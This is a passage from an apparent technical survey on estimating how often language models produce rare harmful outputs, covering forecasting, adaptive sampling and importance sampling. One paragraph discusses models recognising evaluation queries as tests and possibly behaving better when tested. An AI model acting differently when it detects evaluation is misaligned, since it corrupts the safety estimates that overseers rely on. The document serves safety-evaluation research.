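The probability of a fixed string takes little compute to measure and has no sampling noise, because the model computes the probability of each token anyway. However, it is only a lower bound on the probability of disclosing the information, and a loose one if the model has many ways to phrase the answer. The figures of 1.7 and 2.4 come from this measure. The key-word probability is higher, but it matches a real risk only if the user can write the opening of the model's reply. Jones and colleagues used the key-word probability to forecast the share of queries above a threshold, because the fixed-string probabilities were too small for that test.

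Repeated sampling comes closest to the elicitation probability, although checking for a key word is a crude test, since a refusal may contain it too. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries per setting. They kept only the settings where no query in a first batch of 100 had a probability of 0.5 or more. They drew 100 outputs per query, or 500 in settings where fewer than ten queries had any hits, for a total of one to five million outputs per setting.

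The method used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest probability among 1,000 to 10,000 deployment queries. Its average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the evaluation maximum would hold. When the maximum rose from below 0.5 in evaluation to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

The error of 0.17 is hard to compare with 1.7 because it comes from smaller deployments and much higher probabilities. The "true" maximum also came from samples of 100 or 500 outputs. Sampling error hardly matters near 0.5, where the standard error with 100 outputs is 0.05, but it would matter a great deal near 0.01.

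### What errors in the inputs do

A query with no hits has an estimated probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity. The Gumbel-tail fit still works if at least ten other queries have hits, which explains the rule for going to 500 outputs. The log-normal fit uses every score, so the zeros made it unusable in the Haiku run.

Noise is a greater danger because the method selects the highest estimates, which tend to be too high by chance. If 1,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and we draw 100 outputs from each, about 905 queries give no hits, 90 give one, and five give two or more. The top ten estimates are then typically five at 0.02 and five at 0.01, all at least ten times too high. The line fitted through them forecasts a probability of 18% for the worst of 100,000 queries, when the true probability is 0.1%.

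An error in one high score also changes the slope of the line, so the forecast error grows with the distance extrapolated. The table repeats the worked example with the highest probability cut from 0.30% to 0.15%, a change that sampling noise could easily cause.

| Deployment queries | Original forecast | Forecast with the top value halved | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.13 |
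| 100,000 | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | 10.5% | 0.27 |

Even with perfect probability estimates, the forecast would have errors, which Schwarzer and Niekum analyze. One comes from fitting a line to ten random points, which makes the forecast too high on average even if the tail is exactly straight. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected maximum of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, and suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation. But by Schwarzer and Niekum's formula, forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion raises the factor from 4.6 to about 86.

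The bias has two main causes: the i/(m + 1) rule makes the highest scores look less rare than they usually are, and regressing survival on score gives a steeper forecast than regressing score on survival. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove it on a straight tail:

- set the log survival of the i-th highest score to −(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/m)
- regress the scores on these values
- read the line at −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) instead of −log n

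In the worked example, this lowers the forecast from 7.5% to 5.3%.

With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, they find that the remaining random error is typically as large as the error from misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Better formulas of a similar kind could reduce that factor to about 10 at best. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise, but it includes queries that are more ordinary, where the scores are more likely to depart from a straight line.

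A bend makes the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

### Better estimates for each query

Jones and colleagues did not have the compute to estimate, for each query, the probability that a judge would mark an output as harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate it by sampling from a version of the target model that is more prone to harmful outputs and correcting for the difference. The rewording experiment described earlier, with 25 paraphrases of each request, used these estimates.

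Picking the worst of 25 estimates can cause the same selection error as picking the top ten, so Angell and colleagues checked the estimates with plain sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 new outputs for the original wording and for the worst paraphrase.

| Model | Original wordings with a harmful output | Worst paraphrases with a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
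| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The new outputs were not used to choose the paraphrases, so luck in the first estimates cannot explain the difference. A forecast from one wording of each request would miss most of the variation that users' wording introduces.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether they could use some queries to predict the risk of others. They pooled the 7,725 reworded queries, put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of evaluation queries exceed τ, the chance for 100 new queries is 63%. The predictions closely matched the results on the other 70% across a range of thresholds.

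This is good evidence that the estimates for individual queries are accurate enough to be useful, but it is an easy test of forecasting. The formula uses the evaluation set directly, with no fitted line, so it gives zero risk for any threshold above the highest evaluation value. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Because the split was random, almost every request had paraphrases in both sets. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request landed in the deployment set is about one in 7,000. Splitting by request would have shown whether the method can predict the risk of requests it has not seen.

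### Whether deployment resembles the evaluation set

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses for models. They suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test.

An evaluation set drawn from the right distribution can still be too small to include a rare but dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and changing the formula cannot fix the forecast.

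Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this problem in real queries. They took queries marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases, but they generated all their queries for a given substance from a single set of instructions, so those queries are probably more alike than those of real users.

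Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast's error by fine-tuning the model to fit the forecast. On the toxic queries, this cut the squared error by a factor of about three. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

The forecast can fail badly if the evaluation and deployment distributions differ, even by what looks like a small amount. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard distance measures and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment. Eshra and colleagues, who estimate tail probabilities over artificially generated queries, accordingly present their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

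The evidence from real traffic is more encouraging, although it concerns average rates of misbehavior and not the worst query. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.4, the change in users' conversations since the previous model would alone have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. They caution that this does not show the method would work after a large jump in model capabilities.

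A model may also behave differently on queries written for a test than on real ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, and it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the elicitation probabilities used in the forecast will be too low, and so will the forecast.

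## Stopping early on some queries and sampling more from others

The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities, so if an evaluator draws 500 outputs for each of 1,000 queries, 99% of the outputs come from queries whose probabilities the forecast doesn't use. Jones and colleagues noticed this and suggested that evaluators stop sampling a query once the results so far make it unlikely to be in the top ten, but they left the idea for later work.

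Nobody appears to have published a test of this use of early stopping on language models. Jones and colleagues proposed it in the same passage as importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues took up the importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers its estimates as possible inputs to the forecast. The closest work is *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which samples unevenly over queries but estimates a different quantity and favors the queries with the fewest hits. The case for early stopping therefore rests on arithmetic and on results from neighboring fields.

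The best use of extra outputs depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Quantity | Where extra outputs help most |
|---|---|
| Average over queries | New queries, one output each |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Queries whose rates are close to the threshold |
| Highest probabilities in the set | Queries that could be among the highest |
| Chance of a hit if someone tries each query k times | Queries with p near 1/(2k) |

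Errors in the estimates for individual queries cancel in the average, but not in the other quantities, such as the maximum. A single output gives a very poor estimate of one query's rate, either 0 or 1, but the mean of thousands of such estimates is accurate.

### Averages: many queries, few outputs

As before, with m random queries and k outputs for each, the variance of the measured average is

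Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

One output per query is best if only outputs cost anything, but new queries are not always free. Someone may have to write them, and an agent task may need a whole simulated environment. If a new query costs c times as much as an output, the budget is m(c + k), and the best number of outputs per query is

k = √( c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) )

In the earlier model B, where one query in 1,000 has p = 0.1 and the rest have zero, the ratio under the square root is about 9c. The best k is 3 if a query uses as much of the budget as an output, and 30 if it uses a hundred times as much.

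*How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses ρ, the correlation between two outputs to the same query, to measure the waste from sampling a query repeatedly. Sampling k outputs to one query is as informative as sampling k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) outputs to different queries. For model B, ρ is about 0.1, so a hundred outputs to one query are about as informative as nine outputs to different queries.

The evaluator does not know Var(p) in advance, and a pilot study to estimate it can use more model calls than it saves. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used 2,560 model calls for a pilot on math problems generated from templates, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. A pilot that large saves calls overall only if the evaluator reuses its result across many evaluations. In that study, the correlation ρ between problems from the same template was 0.74, and going from five to ten problems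 per template lowered the standard error by only about 2%.

The advice to sample one output per query also applies only while there are unused queries. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) roughly halved the error by spending calls on more questions and wordings instead of repeating the same ones. A strategy that only added questions stopped reducing the error once it had used them all.

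Comparing two models on the same queries also makes the estimated difference between them more precise, because queries that are risky for one model are often risky for the other, and that shared variation cancels in the difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which drew eight outputs per model for each of 200 queries, warns that the error bars reflect this gain only if resampling keeps all models' outputs to a query together.

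### Thresholds and repeated attempts

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the share of queries with p above 1%, and every query has p = 0.5%. With 100 outputs per query, about 9% of the queries will produce two or more hits and appear to be above the threshold, so the evaluator will report 9% when the true share is zero. Adding queries reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias, which only more outputs per query can reduce.

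Banks face the same problem when they estimate the chance that a portfolio loses more than some amount. They simulate many market scenarios (the outer sample), then simulate the portfolio's value within each one (the inner sample). *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2010) works out how to divide a computing budget between the two. The best inner sample size grows only as the cube root of the budget, so with eight times the budget, the best split uses four times as many queries and twice as many outputs per query. The analysis assumes that the inner errors are already small, which is not true of a query with less than one expected hit.

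In *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011) add each inner sample to the scenario whose estimate it is most likely to move across the threshold. Here the scenarios are queries, so the next output goes to the query with the smallest n|p̂ − τ|/σ, where n is its number of outputs so far, p̂ is the fraction of them that are hits, τ is the threshold and σ is the estimated standard deviation of one output.

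With a threshold of 1% and 100 outputs per query, a query with 20 hits scores about 48 and needs no more outputs, while one with two hits scores about 7 and gets more. A query with no hits has an estimated σ of zero, so its score is infinite and the rule never samples it again. But a query at p = 2% shows no hits in 100 outputs 13% of the time. For rare behavior, σ therefore needs a floor. Using its value at the threshold gives the query with no hits a score of 10, so its priority for more sampling is just below that of the query with two hits.

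Kazdan and colleagues estimate the share of queries that succeed at least once in k attempts. Here, the queries with high p need little attention, because a query at p = 0.5 is nearly certain to succeed within ten attempts and a better estimate of its rate changes nothing. For a simple estimator with a known p for every query, they show that the best number of outputs is proportional to

√( p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) )

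which peaks at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for 1,000 attempts. Since p is not known, their rule gives the next output to the query with the fewest hits so far, and breaks ties in favor of the one with the fewest outputs. They then fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to all the counts.

They tested this on benchmarks of coding, mathematics and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per set. Their predictions were more accurate than those of older methods, but on the real data they could not separate the benefit of uneven sampling from the benefit of the better fit. The clear gains from uneven sampling came from synthetic data, for example with one very hard problem among many easy ones. Evaluations of rare harm are usually the reverse, with no hits on most queries. Their rule would rotate through the queries without hits,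 which is almost the same as sampling all of them equally.

### Finding the highest rates

The simplest version of Jones and colleagues' idea takes two passes. The first draws 50 outputs for each of the 1,000 queries, and the second draws 450 more for each of the 100 queries with the most hits. This takes 50,000 + 45,000 = 95,000 outputs instead of 500,000, and those 100 queries still get 500 each.

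A query with p = 0.01 has a 60% chance of producing no hits in 50 outputs, and a query with p = 0.05 has an 8% chance. Suppose a first pass draws 50 outputs from each of 1,000 queries, and 100 queries are then kept for more sampling. Ten of the queries have p = 0.05, 40 have p = 0.01 and 950 have p = 0.001. On average, about 71 queries have at least one hit, and the other 29 places go to queries picked at random from those with none. Each of the ten riskiest queries has about a 7% chance of being dropped, and there is a 54% chance of losing at least one of them.

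Successive halving, also called sequential halving, spreads the elimination over more rounds. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced it in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally among rounds, shares each round's outputs equally among the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses it as one possible schedule for finding the best prompts. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) first screens candidates with equal sampling, then applies a halving method, and recommends keeping the outputs from earlier rounds.

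With about the same budget, halving the 1,000 queries down to 16 takes seven rounds of roughly 13,500 outputs each. Each query gets 13 outputs in the first round, and each of the 16 remaining queries gets 848 in the last.

| Design | Total outputs | Outputs per finalist | Chance of losing a given query at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 for every query | 500,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 50 for every query, 450 more for the best 100 | 95,000 | 500 | 7% |
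| Successive halving to 16 queries | 94,000 | 1,689 | 30% |

Halving gives more precise estimates for the queries that reach the final round, but it drops more of the queries that matter, and nearly all of these losses happen in the first two rounds. Thirteen outputs to a query with p = 0.05 contain no hit about half the time, and whether the query survives then depends on a random choice among the queries with no hits. Evaluations of rare behavior should therefore use a much larger first round than the standard schedule does.

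The 3/n rule determines how large the first pass should be. To keep a query with rate p with 95% probability, the first pass needs about 3/p outputs per query, assuming that one hit is enough to advance. Measuring that query with r expected hits takes r/p outputs. The first pass therefore uses at least 3/r of the outputs in the full design, which is 30% for ten hits and 3% for a hundred. Early stopping saves many outputs when the evaluator needs precise estimates, and far fewer when an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough.

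The forecasting example in the previous section shows how screening can fail. Its highest elicitation probability was 0.3% and its tenth highest was 0.015%. In a first pass of 50 outputs per query, the riskiest query has no hits 86% of the time, and keeping the tenth reliably would take about 20,000 outputs per query. If the screen drops the riskiest query, and the eleventh, at 0.014%, enters the top ten, the forecast for 100,000 deployment queries falls from 7.5% to 2.5% even with perfect estimates for all the others, and the error can't be detected from the remaining data.

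### Dropping queries with a guarantee

An evaluator who wants a guarantee can drop a query only when its upper confidence limit falls below the lower limits of enough others. *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012) gives a method for finding the top k of many options. It repeatedly samples two options: the one in the current top k with the lowest lower limit, and the one outside it with the highest upper limit. It stops when those limits overlap by no more than a chosen margin.

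When the goal is to find the top ten queries, this draws most of the outputs from queries near the boundary between tenth and eleventh place. That identifies the top ten efficiently, but the forecast also depends on their values, most of all the highest, so the evaluator has to sample those ten further.

The choice of confidence limit matters as much here as for a single query. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for the model that another model was derived from, drops candidates using limits of ±√(ln(4t²/α)/(2t)) after t samples. These are Hoeffding-type limits, which do not narrow when the variance is small. With α = 0.05, separating a query with no hits from one where 5% of outputs are hits would take about 19,000 outputs for each, far more than the 500 per query that early stopping was supposed to reduce.

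A betting confidence sequence does better. Dividing a 5% error among 1,000 queries raises the wealth needed to discard a value to 20,000. With the largest possible bets, about 190 clean outputs then rule out a rate of 0.05, and about 990 rule out 0.01. Even so, guaranteeing that no query above 0.05 drops out takes nearly four times as many outputs as the first pass, which used 50. Some evaluators may reasonably prefer the 7% risk, as long as they report it.

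### The winners look riskier than they are

Queries pass a screen partly because of chance hits, so their first-pass estimates tend to be too high. In the example with 1,000 queries, about 46 of the 950 queries at p = 0.001 produce a hit in the first 50 outputs. Their first-pass estimates are therefore at least 0.02, twenty times the true value. Pooling those 50 outputs with the 450 later ones still gives an average estimate of about 0.003, three times the true value. Estimating from the 450 later outputs alone removes the bias and raises the random error by only about 5%.

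Picking the ten highest of the 100 second-pass estimates reintroduces a smaller upward bias. A third batch of 450 outputs for each of the ten finalists corrects it and adds only 4,500 outputs. However, the query with the highest estimate may not be the riskiest one, so its true rate is at most the highest rate in the set, and often lower. On average, its original estimate is above that maximum and its new estimate is below it, so an evaluator should report both.

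Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the same problem the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking. They had automatic tuners search for better configurations of eleven open-weight models on the math and law questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then compared several ways of reporting the tuned score. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, averaged over each combination of subject and tuner. In controlled tests, this overestimate grew with the number of candidates searched.

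Those figures overstate the role of luck. The reference is the expected score of a rule that gives every shortlisted candidate nearly equal weight. A candidate scoring 30% gets only 5% more weight than one scoring 25%, so a truly better winner would beat the reference without any luck. When the winner was chosen on half of the questions and scored on the other half, so that no data was reused, its score still ranged from 0.4 points below the reference to 1.7 above. Reusing the data raised the score by a further 0.2 to 1.8 points, and this increase is a better measure of the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the split many times and averaging the held-out scores. For rare behavior, an evaluator can split each query's outputs in the same way.

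Stopping early also distorts the estimates for queries that do not rank highest. For example, suppose a query has p = 0.5 and the evaluator stops if the first output is clean but draws one more if it is a hit. The final share of hits is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. It averages 0.375 over all runs, which is too low, and 0.75 over the runs that continued, which is too high. An evaluator who wants the average over all queries as well as the top ten can compute the average from the first pass alone, where every query got the same number of outputs. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the counts. They choose queries using only past outcomes, so the choice does not change which beta distribution fits best.

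Some adaptive methods aim only to find failures, and their raw failure counts should not be read as rates. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. Their method keeps a probability distribution over each task's failure rate, draws a random value from each, multiplies it by a score for how harmful a failure would be, and runs the task with the highest product. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for equal sampling.

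A simple rule that ranked tasks by harm score times observed failure rate achieved much of that gain, reaching 82%. By the paper's totals, at least a quarter of the trials failed. A method that learns from failures would have almost nothing to learn from if only one trial in ten thousand failed.

Jones and colleagues tested a related allocation problem, choosing between two sources of queries. A tester with a fixed budget can generate test queries with either a cheap model or a better, more expensive one, and wants the highest elicitation probability. Forecasts from small samples picked the better source in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the source that was more often better. When the two sources differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

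### Drawing risky queries more often

An evaluator who wants the average over queries can select riskier queries more often, using a risk score that takes little compute, and then correct the estimate for the uneven selection. The score might come from a small classifier, an older model's results, or the probability of a fixed harmful string.

Suppose there are N queries, and each draw selects query x with probability π(x). A hit on query x then counts as 1/(N π(x)) instead of 1. If a query is drawn twice as often as under equal sampling, each hit on it counts half as much. The estimate is therefore correct on average whatever the scores are, as long as every query can be selected. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

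For example, a score marks 500 of 10,000 queries as high-risk. Their average elicitation probability is 0.02, compared with 0.0001 for the other 9,500. The average over all 10,000 queries is 0.0011, and the high-risk queries contribute 91% of it. The evaluator can sample 10,000 outputs in total.

| Share of outputs sent to high-risk queries | Weight of a high-risk hit | Weight of a low-risk hit | Relative error | Runs with no low-risk hit |
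|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (equal sampling) | 1 | 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 15% | 61% |
| 91% | 0.055 | 11 | 30% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.051 | 95 | 87% | 99% |

Dividing the outputs evenly between the two groups halves the error, which would take about four times as many outputs under equal sampling. The 91% row shows the result of sampling the two groups in proportion to their risk, which is no better than equal sampling. In general, when hits are rare, selecting each query with probability proportional to its true p gives the same variance as equal sampling. The best choice is proportional to the square root of p. Here, that would send 43% of the outputs to the high-risk group, with an error almost identical to that of the 50% row.

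The bottom row shows the danger of sampling too little from low-risk queries. Only 100 outputs go to them, so 99 runs in 100 contain no hit there. Those runs give an average of about 0.0010 with an apparent error of 7%, which looks excellent. In the remaining run, a single hit on a low-scored query adds 0.0095 to the estimate, nearly nine times the true average. Discarding that hit as an outlier would make the method biased, and the hit also suggests that the score misses some of the risk.

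In practice, scores miss some of the risk. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested per-question inverse weights on four benchmarks in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, using a smaller model's uncertainty as the score. The weights did not beat equal sampling on any benchmark, because the larger model was sometimes unsure on questions where the smaller one was not, and those questions carried large weights.

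Using the score only to sort questions into groups gave better results. The smaller model answers each question ten times, the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning, and the evaluator samples at random within each group. The estimate weights each group's average by the group's size, so it is unbiased for any grouping. With 70 labeled questions, this reduced the squared error by up to 28%, and across experiments it saved an average of 22.9% of the labels.

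Liu and colleagues use a very cautious rule to divide the labels among groups. It is based on Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to its size times its standard deviation. They add 0.75 to the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, so no group gets more than 5/3 times the sampling rate of another. In the example above, a ratio of 5/3 would lower the error only from 30% to 24%, while the even division uses a ratio of 19. Their benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy, where wrong answers are common, so they do not show how reliable a score is when hits are rare.

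Davidov and colleagues use inverse weights for a different purpose, to calibrate their lower bound on the number of tries before an unsafe output. A model first predicts how many outputs each query will need, up to a cap. A random draw then decides whether the query gets that full number or none. To minimize the average weight within the budget, they select each query with probability proportional to one over the square root of its predicted number, up to a maximum of one. The cap on the predicted number also limits the largest weight, and so limits how much one query can distort the calibration.

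They tested it on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 30 million outputs in total. The calibrated bounds held close to 90% of the time, as intended, at every budget, while a simpler allocation that ignored the query gave invalid bounds at small budgets. Because each query's cap has to be set in advance, the method cannot be combined directly with the kind of early stopping that Jones and colleagues proposed.

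### Uneven sampling with continuous monitoring

An evaluator who chooses queries adaptively usually also wants to watch the result and stop when it is precise enough. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. Its estimate starts from the average prediction and adds a weighted correction for each question asked. Bad predictions widen the interval but do not invalidate it. Because the interval assumes that the number of questions is fixed in advance, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* replaces it with confidence sequences, which allow early stopping.

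Uneven sampling forces smaller bets in a betting sequence. The gambler must never be able to lose more than they have, and a rarely drawn question with a huge weight could cause such a loss. To rule out a rate m as too high, the largest permitted bet is 1/(1 − m + 1/(Nh)), where h is the smallest chance of selection for any of the N questions. For small m, this is about 0.5 under equal sampling, but about 0.09 if the least likely question has a tenth of its equal share. With the smaller bet, ruling out a rate takes more than five times as many clean outputs if the predictions are close to zero.

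The experiments, on synthetic data with 500 questions, support this. No sampling rule was best in every setting, and betting sequences with equal sampling were competitive in all of them. Accuracy is easier to estimate than rare harm, where a good risk score helps more, but the limit on bets applies to both.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares keeping a separate confidence sequence for each group of queries with keeping one pooled sequence. The pooled sequence is enough if the evaluator needs only one overall average. Separate sequences let the evaluator report each group and change the mix of groups afterwards, but in a simplified case with J equal groups, they make the interval for the overall average at least √J times wider. Ten groups would then need about ten times as many outputs for the same width.

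For one overall average, the best sample size for each group is proportional to its share of queries times its standard deviation (Neyman's rule). For separate sequences, it is proportional to that product raised to the power 2/3, which divides the samples more evenly. Hait warns that this formula does not suit groups in which nearly every result is the same. Low-risk queries are such a group, since almost all their outputs are clean.

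The 3/n rule gives a better sense of how many samples the low-risk queries need. Suppose the evaluator in the example samples 5,000 outputs for these queries and finds no hits. The 95% upper limit on their rate is then 0.0006. At that limit, they would add 0.00057 to the overall average, more than half of the 0.0010 that the high-risk queries contribute. With only 100 outputs and no hits, the limit on that addition is about 0.028, some 26 times the true average, no matter how many hits the high-risk queries produce.

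## Sampling from a model more prone to the behavior, and correcting for it

Even for a well-chosen query, most samples from the target model are wasted when the behavior is rare. At an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, about 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs don't show it. Importance sampling reduces this waste by sampling from a proposal, usually a less safe variant of the target model that produces the behavior more often. The evaluator then scales down each output that shows the behavior according to how much more likely that output is under the proposal than under the target. The weighting of high-risk queries in the previous section uses the same principle.

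### The estimator and its error

Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives output y to the query, and let Q(y) be the same probability for the proposal. The evaluator draws n outputs from the proposal, and the judge marks the hits. Each hit gets an importance weight, w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by n. A hit that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target does has a weight of 0.001.

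The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels. The average contribution of one draw is the sum, over all outputs that are hits, of

Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = P(y)

and the sum of P(y) over the hits is p. This works for any proposal that can produce every hit the target can produce. If the proposal gives some hit a probability of zero, that hit's share of p is missing from the estimate no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

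The size of the error depends on two numbers. One is q, the share of the proposal's outputs that are hits. The other is C, the squared coefficient of variation of the hits' weights, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The relative error is

√( ((1 + C)/q − 1) / n )

The formula follows from the variance of one draw. Hits occur at rate q and the average contribution per draw is p, so the average weight of a hit is p/q, and the average squared weight is (1 + C)(p/q)². Multiplying by q accounts for the clean outputs, and subtracting p² gives this variance. Dividing by np² and taking the square root gives the formula. If the proposal is the target, then q = p and C = 0, and the formula reduces to the one for plain sampling.

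The error is zero when q = 1 and C = 0, that is, when every output is a hit and all the weights are equal. Only the target model conditioned on a hit achieves this. It gives each hit y the probability P(y)/p, so every weight equals p and a single sample gives the exact answer. But computing these probabilities requires knowing p, and the obvious way to sample from this distribution, running the target until it produces a hit, takes 1/p tries on average. A good proposal approximates this distribution by making all the target's hits more common by about the same factor.

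### A worked example

Take p = 10⁻⁴, a proposal that hits 20% of the time, and 500 samples, which give about 100 hits.

| C | Relative error | Plain outputs needed for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 9% | 1,250,000 | 2,500-fold |
| 1 | 13% | 556,000 | 1,100-fold |
| 10 | 33% | 93,000 | 185-fold |
| 100 | 100% | 10,000 | 20-fold |
| 2,000 | 450% | 500 | none |

The proposal makes hits 2,000 times more common in every row, so the hit rate alone is a poor measure of a proposal's quality. Above C = 2,000, plain sampling would be more accurate.

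C can easily reach 100. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 hits from the proposal are "heavy" and account for 90% of p, while the other 992 are "light" and account for 10%. A heavy hit then has a weight of about 0.056, a light hit has a weight of about 0.00005, and C is 100. A run of 500 samples contains 0.8 heavy hits on average.

The effective sample size describes the same loss as a number of hits. For hits with weights w₁, w₂, and so on, it is

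(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Five hits of equal weight have an effective sample size of 5, but with weights 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 it falls to 1.08, because the last hit almost completely determines the estimate. On average, the effective sample size is roughly the number of hits divided by 1 + C, so the 100 hits in the example have an effective sample size of about 1 when C is 100. The relative error is about one over the square root of the effective sample size.

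The effective sample size should count only the hits, because clean outputs contribute nothing to the estimate, whatever their weights. A proposal that produces almost nothing but hits matches the target very poorly overall, so its effective sample size over all outputs can be tiny even when the estimate is excellent.

### Why long outputs spread the weights

A language model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the importance weight is also a product, with one factor per token, and small differences between the two models compound. Suppose that, among the hits, the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the models typically differ by about 10% on a token. For an output of L tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has variance 0.01L, and C is approximately e^(0.01L) − 1.

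| Output length | C | Saving over plain sampling (p = 10⁻⁴, q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.65 | 1,400-fold |
| 100 tokens | 1.7 | 800-fold |
| 500 tokens | 147 | 13-fold |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 | none (plain sampling needs 11 times fewer) |

Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the growth, which is a serious concern for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the estimator to such models and to conversations with several turns, but the weight must then cover all the reasoning tokens, or all the model's turns. They tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason first.

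Long samples do not always make the weights vary too much, though. For example, the probability of getting 90 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, 58% of its samples are hits, and 500 samples give a relative error of 10%. Each weight is a product of 100 factors, but nearly all of the estimate comes from hits with 90 or 91 heads, which have similar weights.

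### How many samples a proposal needs

The variance can make importance sampling look worse than it is, because a few enormous weights that almost never occur can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the proposal from the ideal one. For a rare behavior, D is the average of

ln( P(y) / (p × Q(y)) )

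over the hits that the target itself would produce. They prove that about e^D samples are both necessary and sufficient for an estimate close to p in relative terms. With plain sampling, D is ln(1/p), which gives the familiar 1/p. For the biased coin, e^D is only about 5. (The paper uses the same coin example, but its figures of 10⁴⁵ samples for plain sampling and 10²⁸ for the biased coin are miscalculated.)

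The theorem determines the sample size only up to a factor that depends on how much the logarithm varies from hit to hit. With far fewer than e^D samples, the estimate is very likely to be too low, which is dangerous in safety work because it makes the behavior look rarer than it is.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges to p if and only if w(y)/(np) becomes negligible for nearly all the hits the target would produce. This means that no typical hit can be a noticeable part of the total by itself. The worked example fails this test because one heavy hit among 500 samples adds 1.1 times p to the estimate. Beh and colleagues also prove that the estimate can fail to converge even when the expected number of hits grows without limit.

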